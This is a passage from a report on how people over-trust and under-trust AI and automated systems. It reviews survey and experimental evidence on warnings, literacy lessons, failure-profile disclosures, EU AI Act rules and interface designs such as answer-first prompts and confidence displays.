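People may rely too much on a machine until they notice an error, and too little afterwards. That would reconcile these findings with the experiments in which people followed machines into obvious mistakes. For advice on forecasts, this explanation has good experimental support. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey chose at random who would see an algorithm's forecasts, so their experiments show that seeing it perform, errors included, made people less willing to use it. Prahl and Van Swol found that reliance fell more sharply after errors by a computer than after errors by a person.

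It also fits some of the evidence on overreliance. The Greek teachers had to find the wrong score for themselves, and nobody told the drone operators whether their answers were right. Many of them may never have realised the machine was wrong. The evidence from the emergency robots does not fit, because participants had watched the robots get lost and still followed them. Time pressure may explain this, but no experiment has yet varied both the pressure and the robot's earlier errors.

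Visible errors may explain public fear of driverless cars, but this is conjecture. Most Americans have never ridden in one, so they know about the cars' mistakes mainly from news and videos. A clip of a stopped driverless taxi might affect people the way bad advice they received themselves does, or it might only confirm what they already believed.

### Users and bystanders

Another possibility is that users feel safe because they choose the machine and benefit from it, while bystanders feel exposed to a risk they did not choose. Surveys of driverless cars give this little support. YouGov asked people how safe they would feel in different roles, and asked the same about cars with human drivers:

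| Role | Would feel safe with driverless cars | Would feel unsafe with driverless cars | Would feel safe with only human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 29% | 61% | 81% |
| Pedestrian | 27% | 62% | 65% |
| Driver | 31% | 58% | 69% |

People felt much safer as passengers than as pedestrians with human drivers, but that difference almost disappeared with driverless cars. In *America meets the self-driving car*, a 2026 survey of 8,567 American adults, Batur and Pendyala also found little difference between these roles for driverless cars. About 25% would be comfortable riding alone in one, 22% walking or cycling near one, and 25% driving beside one.

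People who have ridden in a driverless car are more comfortable with the cars than people who have not. Among past riders, 72% would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of others. A Pew Research Center survey found a similar gap, with 40% of past riders saying they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of others (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). But past riders in Batur and Pendyala's survey were also about three times as likely to be comfortable walking near the cars, so being a passenger cannot be the whole explanation.

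Riding may reassure people, or people who already feel safe may be more likely to ride. The second explanation could account for the entire gap between riders and non-riders. About 7% of Batur and Pendyala's respondents had ridden. If riding changed nobody's mind, comfortable people would have to be about eight times as likely as others to have ridden to produce these figures, which is believable because nervous people can easily avoid the service. An experiment could separate the explanations by giving free rides to randomly chosen people and later comparing their answers with those of people who got none. Until someone does this, the claim that riding removes the fear is conjecture.

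### What people say and what they do

People may also say they distrust machines but rely on them anyway. In a single experiment, the Greek teachers rated the AI below a colleague but left more of its harsh error uncorrected. This difference between what people say and what they do cannot explain all the conflicting results, however, because Prahl and Van Swol measured behavior and still found that people sharply reduced their reliance on the computer.

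In a YouGov poll of 1,002 American adults, 78% said they would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one if the price and convenience were the same. Yet Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The two figures are compatible, because a small number of confident regular customers could account for the rides while the wary majority stays away. In the Los Angeles survey, only 5% of residents had used a driverless service in the previous year, compared with 28% for services such as Uber and Lyft.

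Some riders may also choose driverless taxis for reasons that have little to do with safety. In YouGov's May survey, 45% saw not having to tip as an advantage of driverless taxis and 40% chose availability at all hours, compared with 17% who chose fewer accidents. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo had declined even as more of them considered using it. A rising number of rides is therefore weak evidence that people feel safer. To find out whether individuals act against their stated fears, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and record how risky they think the cars are and which taxis they take.

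## What to tell people about how a system fails

Someone who dreads driverless taxis and someone who feels completely safe in them may both not know that the cars have driven into closed freeway lanes. A general warning would make the first person more afraid without telling either of them about this problem. To calibrate people's trust better, information has to make them trust a system less where it fails, but not where it works.

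Companies and regulators can tell people four things about a system, each more specific than the one before:

1. AI is in use.
2. AI can make mistakes.
3. This system makes mistakes at a certain rate, such as one case in 20.
4. This system makes mistakes on certain kinds of case, in a certain direction, with or without warning.

A system's *failure profile* is how often it fails, in which situations, what warning there is, and what harm results. An error rate covers only how often it fails.

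### Labels that reveal the use of AI

An "AI-generated" label contains no information about errors, so its effect depends on what people already believe about AI. If they think machines are objective, the label could even reassure them.

Researchers in China tested such a label in 2024 on 433 people, who rated the credibility of eight short posts about food safety and disease. GPT-4 had written the posts in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice that AI had generated the text. The notice lowered the credibility ratings of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised those of false posts.

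The researchers suggest that the label triggered the machine heuristic and made false claims look factual, but they did not measure this. The label also moved ratings of both kinds of post towards the middle of the scale, which could happen if people who saw it paid less attention to the text. Eight posts are too few for a firm conclusion, and other experiments have found that such labels lower credibility whether or not the content is true.

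*The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment on public health messages with 1,500 people. Readers who were told at the start that AI had written the messages found them less credible and retained 17% less of the information. But trust in the source fell substantially when readers found out only later. Organisations therefore have a good reason to be open about using AI, even though a label doesn't help people find the AI's mistakes.

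### Warnings and error rates

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings using a simulated AI that failed on only one kind of case. Participants looked at images of tissue and judged whether dark or light cells were more common, which determined whether the patient had a fictitious disease. The AI suggested an answer for each of 60 images and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of colours (40% dark cells and 60% light in the first experiment, the reverse in the other two). Participants then judged 25 more images without the AI.

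The first experiment split 175 students into three groups. One read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the third read nothing about its accuracy. In the second experiment, 198 people read that AI can help reduce human error, and half also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but worked without AI throughout.

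The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of image the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | What people received | Errors in the first 60 images | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | AI, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | AI, no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | AI, warning | 17% | 14% |
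| 2 | AI, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI, warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning, no AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that telling people an error rate protects them better than telling them an accuracy rate, but the evidence is weak. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group given no figure, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly.

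Vicente and Matute describe an experiment in which Kim and Song also found no difference between the two wordings. Participants chose items for surviving in a desert, with suggestions from an AI. Those who read either figure trusted the AI less and accepted fewer of its suggestions than those who read neither. Lacson and colleagues did find that the wording mattered in an older experiment, in which people looked for one letter among others. Giving people any figure may make them more careful, but it is unclear whether "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct".

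The students' own estimates of the AI's error rate show why an average is not enough. Those who had read no figure followed the AI's bad advice most often, yet their estimates were the most accurate. They guessed afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, when the true rate was 17%. The "20% wrong" group guessed 27%, and the "80% correct" group guessed 35%.

The general warning was unreliable too. It cut errors from about 30% to 17% in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was on. About 85% of the warned group in the third experiment who used the AI said they had noticed it making mistakes, so their errors did not come from believing it was perfect.

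People without the AI did much better. The published error rates imply these average totals over the 60 images:

- with AI and a warning: 3.8 errors
- with AI and no warning: 3.9 errors
- with a warning but no AI: 1.9 errors

The AI did help with some images. On the opposite mix of colours, where its advice was correct, warned users of the AI made errors 5% of the time, compared with 13% for people working alone. If they had ignored the AI on its one bad kind of image and used it for everything else, they could have expected about one error:

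(10 × 4%) + (10 × 5%) + (10 × 1%) = 1.0

The last term covers another mix of colours, on which they occasionally made errors. The calculation assumes that people who ignored the AI would do as well as people who never had it. The warnings did not identify which images to doubt, so no group had the information needed to try this.

The warning may have had some benefit after the AI was turned off. People who had used the AI without a warning still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is only weak evidence that a warning stops people from learning an AI's mistakes.

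### Lessons about AI

In the first tissue experiment, telling people about the AI's errors did not make them worse at judging the images it got right. But the task was easy enough to do without the AI, so people lost little by distrusting good advice. General scepticism could do more harm on a harder task.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight mathematics puzzles with suggested answers from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Nineteen students first spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, where it can go wrong and how to use it. The other 17 read only a short introduction.

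| | Short introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected correct advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Right decision about the advice | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The last row is the average of how often students rejected wrong advice and how often they accepted correct advice. The lesson reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 7 points and of correct advice by 18, so the students became more suspicious without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Only the fall in acceptance of correct advice was statistically significant. With so few students, the effect on acceptance of wrong advice could be anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise, so a useful effect is still possible.

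Peters and Scharlau found something similar in two experiments in which people classified images with advice from an AI, and the quality of that advice declined over time. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from their German research centre, TRR 318.

Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. In the workshop, pupils discussed faulty answers from language models, predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, and revised the prompt if it did not. Two days later, all 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of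 the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52% of these incomplete prompts, while other pupils accepted 67%. Both groups accepted most of the good prompts (74% and 79%). After accepting an incomplete prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. Workshop pupils also became better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

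This looks more like calibration than general distrust, because most of the change was on the incomplete prompts, which deserved suspicion. But the workshop's effects on good and incomplete prompts did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The school also assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the later test, so differences between the pupils may explain some of the improvement.

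Another approach is to teach people when to avoid a tool. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to see an animation, a set of images or neither. Both lessons made people less willing to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions and did not change their willingness to ask lower-risk ones. The trial measured people's intentions, not what they later did. The lessons sorted questions by how much harm a wrong answer could cause, not by how likely ChatGPT is to get them wrong.

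### Telling people where a system fails

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) comes closest to testing a failure profile. The researchers asked 225 people to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. A third worked alone. The rest had help from an AI and read that it was 90% accurate. Of the 30 items each person saw, ten came from two groups on which the AI did much worse. Half of the people with AI help also saw a note beside each of those ten items, giving the AI's accuracy on that kind of item.

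The notes could improve accuracy in two ways. People corrected the AI's mistakes on the items with notes, and they tended to rely on it more for the others. A general warning fails to produce this pattern of less reliance where the system is weak and more where it is strong. People's ratings of how much they trusted the AI and how helpful it was did not change significantly, which shows why a single rating of trust can miss an improvement in calibration.

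The benefit depended on whether the AI's mistakes were already obvious and whether people could correct them. Telling someone that an AI confuses two species of bird helps little if that person can't tell them apart either. The notes also appeared beside the relevant items, so people did not have to recognise a difficult case themselves or remember an earlier notice.

Other studies suggest that specific information helps only sometimes. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied less on wrong advice after reading that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people followed incorrect advice even after learning about the AI's limitations and possible sources of error.

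Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested what happens when members of the public learn about a medical system's weaknesses. They showed 418 people in Britain 15 predictions about whether skin lesions were cancerous. One group saw no examples beforehand. Another saw one confident and one unconfident prediction, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result. Three more groups saw examples but weren't told about the effect of altering photographs.

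Learning about the weakness did not reduce trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in the individual predictions averaged 0.73 in the group that learned about it and 0.67 in the group that saw no examples. Admitting a flaw may make a system's makers seem more honest, or people may feel more comfortable with a system they know more about. Higher trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

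Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. Part of that result comes from their measure of calibration, which is the distance between a person's trust and the system's accuracy on the cases that person saw. If everyone reported trust of 0.70 regardless of the cases they saw, people whose cases had an accuracy of 0.70 would look perfectly calibrated, and people whose cases had an accuracy of 0.50 would not. The choice of cases explained about 6% of the variation in trust itself, and the information people received explained about another 5%. Trust calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

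### A notice for an automated grader

Suppose a company advertises an essay grader as "never tired, 95% accurate". Both claims could be true. If the program scores each essay separately, its marks will not drift downwards through the pile as they did in the university records that Pei and colleagues analysed. But "never tired" rules out a human failing without describing the failures the program adds, and a teacher can't tell from "95% accurate" which essays to reread.

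A more useful notice might look like this. All the figures are invented.

> **Essay grader, version 4**
>
> Scores run from 0 to 10. We count a score as wrong if it is at least two points away from the mark two teachers agreed on, because an error of that size can decide whether a student passes. In a test on 1,000 essays by 14-year-olds, 50 scores were wrong. These figures apply only to version 4. Reread every essay under 150 words, even if the program reports high confidence, and every essay over 600 words that contains many spelling mistakes. We have not tested the program on poems or on work by students who are still learning English, so grade these yourself. If several scores in a class look wrong in the same way, stop using the program and contact us, because the same fault may affect other schools.

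A table would accompany it:

| Kind of essay | Essays | Wrong scores | Direction of the errors | Does confidence drop on wrong scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 150 words | 100 | 20 | 18 too high, 2 too low | No |
| Over 600 words, many spelling mistakes | 100 | 15 | 1 too high, 14 too low | On 10 of the 15 |
| All others | 800 | 15 | 7 too high, 8 too low | On 9 of the 15 |

Suppose teachers have time to reread 200 of the 1,000 essays and correct every wrong score they find. If they know only that the program is 95% accurate, they might choose the 200 at random and catch about 10 errors (5% of 200). If they reread the last 200 in the pile, where a tired person would make the most mistakes, they would also catch about 10. With the notice, they would reread the two weak groups and catch 35 of the 50 errors.

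The direction of the errors matters because students are more likely to complain about a low score than a high one. A school that relied on complaints might find many of the long essays that scored too low, but few of the short essays that scored too high. It could then wrongly conclude that the program's only error was scoring essays too low.

The confidence column has a similar purpose. Teachers need to know before they use the system whether a high confidence figure is meaningful, and on the short essays in this example it is not. How to show uncertainty during use is a question of interface design.

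Such a notice can also mislead. Cabrera and colleagues found that people relied more on the AI for items without a note, which helps only if the notes cover all of its serious weaknesses. If the company had never tested essays written as letters and its program scored most of them wrongly, a detailed notice that didn't mention letters could make teachers less likely to check them. The company therefore also needs to list what it has not tested.

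A system that is accurate in one place may not be accurate in another. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes research on models that diagnose illness from chest X-rays. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second, although their average performance there still looked high. A school should likewise ask whether the essays used to test a system resembled those of its own students.

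Developers should correct failures instead of describing them when they can. But as Cabrera and colleagues point out, correcting one problem in a model can cause others, and the necessary training data may be expensive or hard to find. A notice can help in the meantime if it is short and tells people what to do.

The advertisement's first claim could even put people off. The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as Better Than Humans* describes four experiments in which presenting AI as better than people could make consumers see it as a threat to humanity, especially if they were already anxious about AI. "Never tired" is a milder claim, so it may not have this effect. Researchers could give teachers either the advertisement or the notice, then count how many wrong scores they correct and how many right ones they change.

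### Rules on disclosure and safety claims

European Union law will require something close to a failure profile for some systems. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to tell the organisations that use them how accurate the systems are and what known circumstances could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, providers must also describe how the systems perform for particular groups of people. High-risk uses include evaluating what students have learned, so these requirements would normally apply to an automated essay grader.

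Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and override them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* objects that the article calls for human oversight without examining how AI affects the overseers' decisions. Vicente and Matute's experiments support this concern, since most participants noticed that the AI made mistakes and many still followed it.

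The instructions required by Article 13 go to the organisation that uses the system, such as a school, so the teacher who checks the scores may never read them. Even if the manual is complete, she might miss the advice to reread short essays if it is on page 60.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, including education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

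Regulators can also act against misleading claims. In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading, because the system requires the driver to keep watching the road. The department delayed a suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars to give the company time to change its marketing. In February 2026, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the term in its California marketing.

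The case concerned a name that suggested an ability the system did not have. A claim that software never gets drunk or tired would be harder to challenge, because it is true. It could mislead people only through what they infer from it or what the company leaves out. Requiring companies to publish failure rates alongside safety claims would address the omission more directly than banning false names.

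The American rule on reporting driverless-car crashes does not require companies to report how far or where their cars drove, so the figures are hard to compare. Suppose two companies each report 12 crashes, one over 2 million miles and the other over 12 million. Their rates are 6 and 1 per million miles, but the public would see the same number for both. Comparing the rates would still be unfair if one company drove mainly on quiet suburban roads and the other in a city centre.

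Slotkin proposes that the government require every operator to publish crash rates per mile and by location. Regulators would check the crash and injury data against police and insurance records. This would let people compare companies, but passengers would still need to know about specific weaknesses, such as trouble with closed lanes or floodwater, that may not show up in a crash rate.

Companies may resist publishing their failures for fear of lawsuits. Slotkin gives a counterexample from medicine. In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors, explaining what had happened and offering compensation when it was at fault. A 2010 study found that new claims and lawsuits had fallen. The result is encouraging, but the hospitals also compensated patients, so it does not show what disclosure alone would achieve.

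## Interface designs that change how much people rely on AI

A teacher may forget even a well-written notice about an AI essay grader by the fiftieth essay. Designers can also change the screen where she accepts or rejects each score. For example, they can ask for her own mark first, show how certain each score is, or send her some essays without a score. These designs address different causes of misplaced trust, but most take extra time or lead people to reject some good advice.

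### Asking for the person's own answer first

A person who answers before seeing the AI's suggestion has nothing to anchor on, unlike the Greek teachers. Answering first is an example of a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes someone think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea, which predates AI advice, to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose.

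In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three interface designs on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. In one design, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

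The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row can be calculated from the other two because the AI was right on three quarters of the meals.

| Meals | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong, 48% of choices followed it, compared with 64% when the suggestion appeared at once. The three versions did not differ significantly from one another. But they recovered less than half of the accuracy that the wrong advice had cost, and people did no better over all the meals because they also seem to have used less of the good advice:

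change in accuracy = (25% × 19 points gained) − (75% × 5 points lost) ≈ +1 point

The 5-point loss comes from rounded averages and may partly be chance. If it is real, the same design would reduce overall accuracy when used with a more accurate system. With an AI that is wrong in only 5% of cases, the change would be (5% × 19) − (95% × 5), a loss of about 4 points. The design would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least five times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

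The people who resisted wrong advice best also tended to like and trust their version of the system least. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the immediate suggestion, though no harder to use. Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by their *need for cognition*, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. People with high and low need for cognition both became better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only those with a high need became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

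Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that giving people only part of an explanation reduced their overreliance on wrong suggestions in two studies, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one on correcting spelling and grammar. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting chatbot users from manipulation, describes a 373-person experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. They failed especially among people with a low need for cognition, meaning those less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking.

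Another drawback is the time these designs take. A 30-second wait on each of 200 essays would add 100 minutes to a teacher's evening. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people may accept a model's output unchecked when they lack the time or capacity to process what a task demands. The person checking the output gets tired even though the program doesn't, so a design that requires effort on every case may work worst at the end of the pile.

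### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence figure could help people trust a system more in some cases than in others, provided it is lower when the system is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a program makes 10 errors in 100 answers. If it shows "90% sure" beside every answer, the figure is correct on average, but someone with time to check 20 answers will find about 2 errors. If it shows "97.5% sure" on 80 answers and "60% sure" on the other 20, and both figures are accurate, the same person can check those 20 and find 8 errors.

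A confidence figure that does not track error can do harm by making wrong answers look safe. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that showing the AI's confidence did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. In the meal experiment, people who saw a message giving the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low did no better than those who saw only an explanation.

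Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, made sure that their figure tracked error. They used nearly 42,000 statements drawn from Wikipedia, each with a label of true or false, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge each one. From the probabilities the model gave to its possible next words, they calculated a raw score:

raw score = probability of "true" ÷ (probability of "true" + probability of "false")

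They then sorted the statements into 200 groups by raw score and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. If 70% of a group were true, people saw 70% for every statement in it. This correction works only for statements like those in the collection, so a company would have to repeat it when the material changes.

In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements while seeing this figure, and they classified 73.5% correctly. They could look things up and earned more for being right. From these results, Agarwal and colleagues predicted an accuracy of 67.3% for people without the AI and 73.2% for people who saw only one of three levels, like a traffic light. A second experiment supported both predictions. A simple signal may be enough, but the three levels also appeared as percentages, so the experiment does not show whether words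 such as "likely true" would work as well.

Confidence figures also affect how hard people work. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI reported certainty than when it gave a probability of 50%. This is sensible if the figures are accurate, but it leaves little protection against high-confidence errors.

### Explanations

Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people an AI's explanations or confidence figures made no significant difference to joint performance, even though explanations are supposed to let people see when a system's reasoning has gone wrong. They compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

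Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). The experiment by Cabrera and colleagues on fake reviews and birds gives an example of each:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
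| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. An explanation of why a review looks fake may not help someone who cannot judge the explanation.

People may not read an AI's explanation closely. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people prefer to avoid the effort of weighing every explanation, so they form a general impression of the AI's competence instead. Simply having an explanation can improve that impression. Language models make this worse because, as Schneier and Sanders point out, they can produce plausible explanations for absurd answers.

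A rough rule shows how an explanation can help or harm. Checking an answer is worth the effort if

believed chance of an error × cost of missing it > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes two minutes, a missed error wastes 30 minutes, and the user thinks the AI is wrong 10% of the time. The user expects a check to save three minutes on average, which is more than it takes, so they check. If a fluent explanation lowers their estimate to 5%, the expected saving falls to a minute and a half and they stop checking, although the real error rate has not changed. An explanation that cut the check to one minute would make checking worthwhile even at the 5% estimate.

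*AI Watchdog* summarises five maze studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. People can easily trace a highlighted route through a maze, but checking a paragraph that defends the route may take longer than finding another one. Similarly, an essay grader that marks the sentence it penalised lets a teacher check the penalty quickly.

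People also need to find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's results. Only ten included a condition in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With feedback, they tended to perform better (g = 0.3), but the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

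Berger and colleagues acknowledge that these are comparisons between different studies, none of which randomly assigned feedback. Feedback is also hard to provide outside a laboratory. A teacher who accepts a wrong score may never find out, and a doctor may learn of a mistake months later.

### How human the system seems

Designers can also change a system's name, face or voice. Wagner and colleagues, whom Buçinca and colleagues cite, advise against features that encourage people to see robots as human. This advice is supported by Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, in which people were more likely to hand every problem to an AI presented as "Morgan" than to one presented as a black box.

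Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, propose that every talking AI and robot should use a ring modulator, a device that once gave actors robotic voices. It multiplies the voice by a steady tone:

output = voice × tone

Multiplying two tones produces new tones at the sum and difference of their frequencies. Multiplying a part of the voice at 200 vibrations per second by a tone at 50 produces tones at 150 and 250, which gives the speech its metallic sound. Schneier and Raghavan prefer this metallic sound to a spoken label because listeners could recognise it in any language, even from a second of audio. A reader of Schneier's blog replied that such voices are grating.

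Under the proposal, people would know that they are talking to a machine, but not when the machine is likely to be wrong. A robotic voice is a reasonable protection against impersonation, but the findings on human-like robots are mixed, so it could increase or reduce reliance.

### Whether AI should make human-like mistakes

Developers could also change the kinds of mistakes AI systems make. Schneier and Sanders suggest research into training models to make mistakes more like people's, for example by penalising a model more heavily for errors that people find hard to understand. People could then use the habits and institutions they already have for catching human error. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* describes a similar standard, proposed by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, under which a system may make mistakes that a person might make, but not absurd ones.

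The other line of research is to build new ways of catching machine errors. Because a model doesn't get annoyed by repetition, a user can ask it the same question several times in different words and combine the answers. If each answer has an independent 90% chance of being right, the majority of three will be right

0.9³ + (3 × 0.9² × 0.1) = 97.2%

of the time. But if the model gets 5% of questions wrong every time and its other errors are random, the majority will be right only about 94% of the time. Repetition removes inconsistency, but it cannot correct a fixed blind spot. It does, however, turn the absence of fatigue into a practical safeguard instead of a reason to relax.

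The argument against AI that makes human-like mistakes is that people may be unable to catch them. Suppose a person and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 20 wrong. If they miss the same 20, they always agree, so the person gets no sign of the errors. If their errors never overlap, they disagree on 40 questions, and one of them is right each time. A person who always knew which answer to trust would then get all 100 right.

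*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* tested how people respond to decision aids in practice. The researchers first asked 305 people to judge whether someone in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to see a partner again. This showed which cases people found hard. The researchers then built equally accurate decision aids that failed on different cases: the ones people usually got wrong, the ones people usually got right, or a random selection.

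Another 596 people answered 50 questions each, first alone and then with an aid's advice. They learned the correct answers during the first 25 questions, so they could notice the aid's weaknesses. The table compares the two extremes, and its last two columns come from the study's statistical model.

| Where the aid fails | Disagreements per 100 answers | Times people switched | Accepted opposing advice when it was right | Accepted opposing advice when it was wrong |
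|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where people usually fail | 26 | 11 | 47% | 34% |
| Where people usually succeed | 57 | 15 | 36% | 12% |

People accepted 43% of the advice that contradicted their own answers when it came from the aid with human-like errors, and 26% when it came from the other aid. They were also nearly three times as likely to give up a correct answer for wrong advice from the aid with human-like errors. They thought this aid was about 6 percentage points more accurate, although the two were equally accurate, so its human-like errors made it seem safer, though it was not.

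The researchers saw no evidence that either kind of aid helped people tell good advice from bad. In their model, however, the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong advice was 24 points for the aid with unusual errors and 13 points for the human-like one, which suggests some difference. This is probably because the unusual errors fell on easy questions, where people had good reason to trust themselves. Final accuracy was also slightly higher with the unusual errors, but the difference was barely significant, and people missed much of the aid's potential benefit.

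The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups combining doctors and AI were more accurate than either alone because their different errors cancelled out. This benefit depends on doctors judging independently. A doctor who has already seen the AI's diagnosis may simply repeat it, which is another reason to ask for the person's answer first.

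Whether unusual or human-like errors are better therefore depends on how people use the system. Unusual errors are easier to catch when a person answers every case independently. But a supervisor who checks only the cases that look difficult will miss errors on easy-looking ones, so human-like errors would be safer in that setting. Making errors more human-like is a poor choice if its main effect is to make people more comfortable.

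### Prompts that respond to a user's trust

The right amount of reassurance or caution differs between users and can change during a conversation. Some researchers want systems to estimate a user's trust and respond when it seems too high or too low. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that compares two running estimates on a scale from 0 to 1:

trust gap = estimate of the user's trust − estimate of the system's trustworthiness

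The estimate of trust depends mostly on whether users accept the chatbot's answers, and partly on their ratings. If the gap is larger than a set threshold, such as 0.06 for legal work, the chatbot warns users to verify its output. If the gap is equally far below zero, the chatbot tells users that it generally performs well and that they can rely on it. The researchers can also have the chatbot correct or explain an answer.

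In one study, fifteen people used an AI system for hiring, financial or legal tasks while a hidden observer introduced flaws and scored the system's trustworthiness. In one legal session, a flaw lowered the trustworthiness estimate from 0.73 to 0.49, while the estimate of the user's trust in the system stayed at 0.88. The trust estimate fell to 0.65 at the next step, after the user had rated the flawed answer.

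Such reactions were uncommon. The user's estimated trust did not change after 16 of 25 flaws. The warning alone left trust unchanged in 21 of 26 steps where it was too high, which fits Vicente and Matute's finding that a general warning is unreliable. The observer used corrections in six steps where trust was too high. The gap between the user's trust and the system's score narrowed in all six, mainly because a correction automatically raises that score. The user's trust also rose in three of them.

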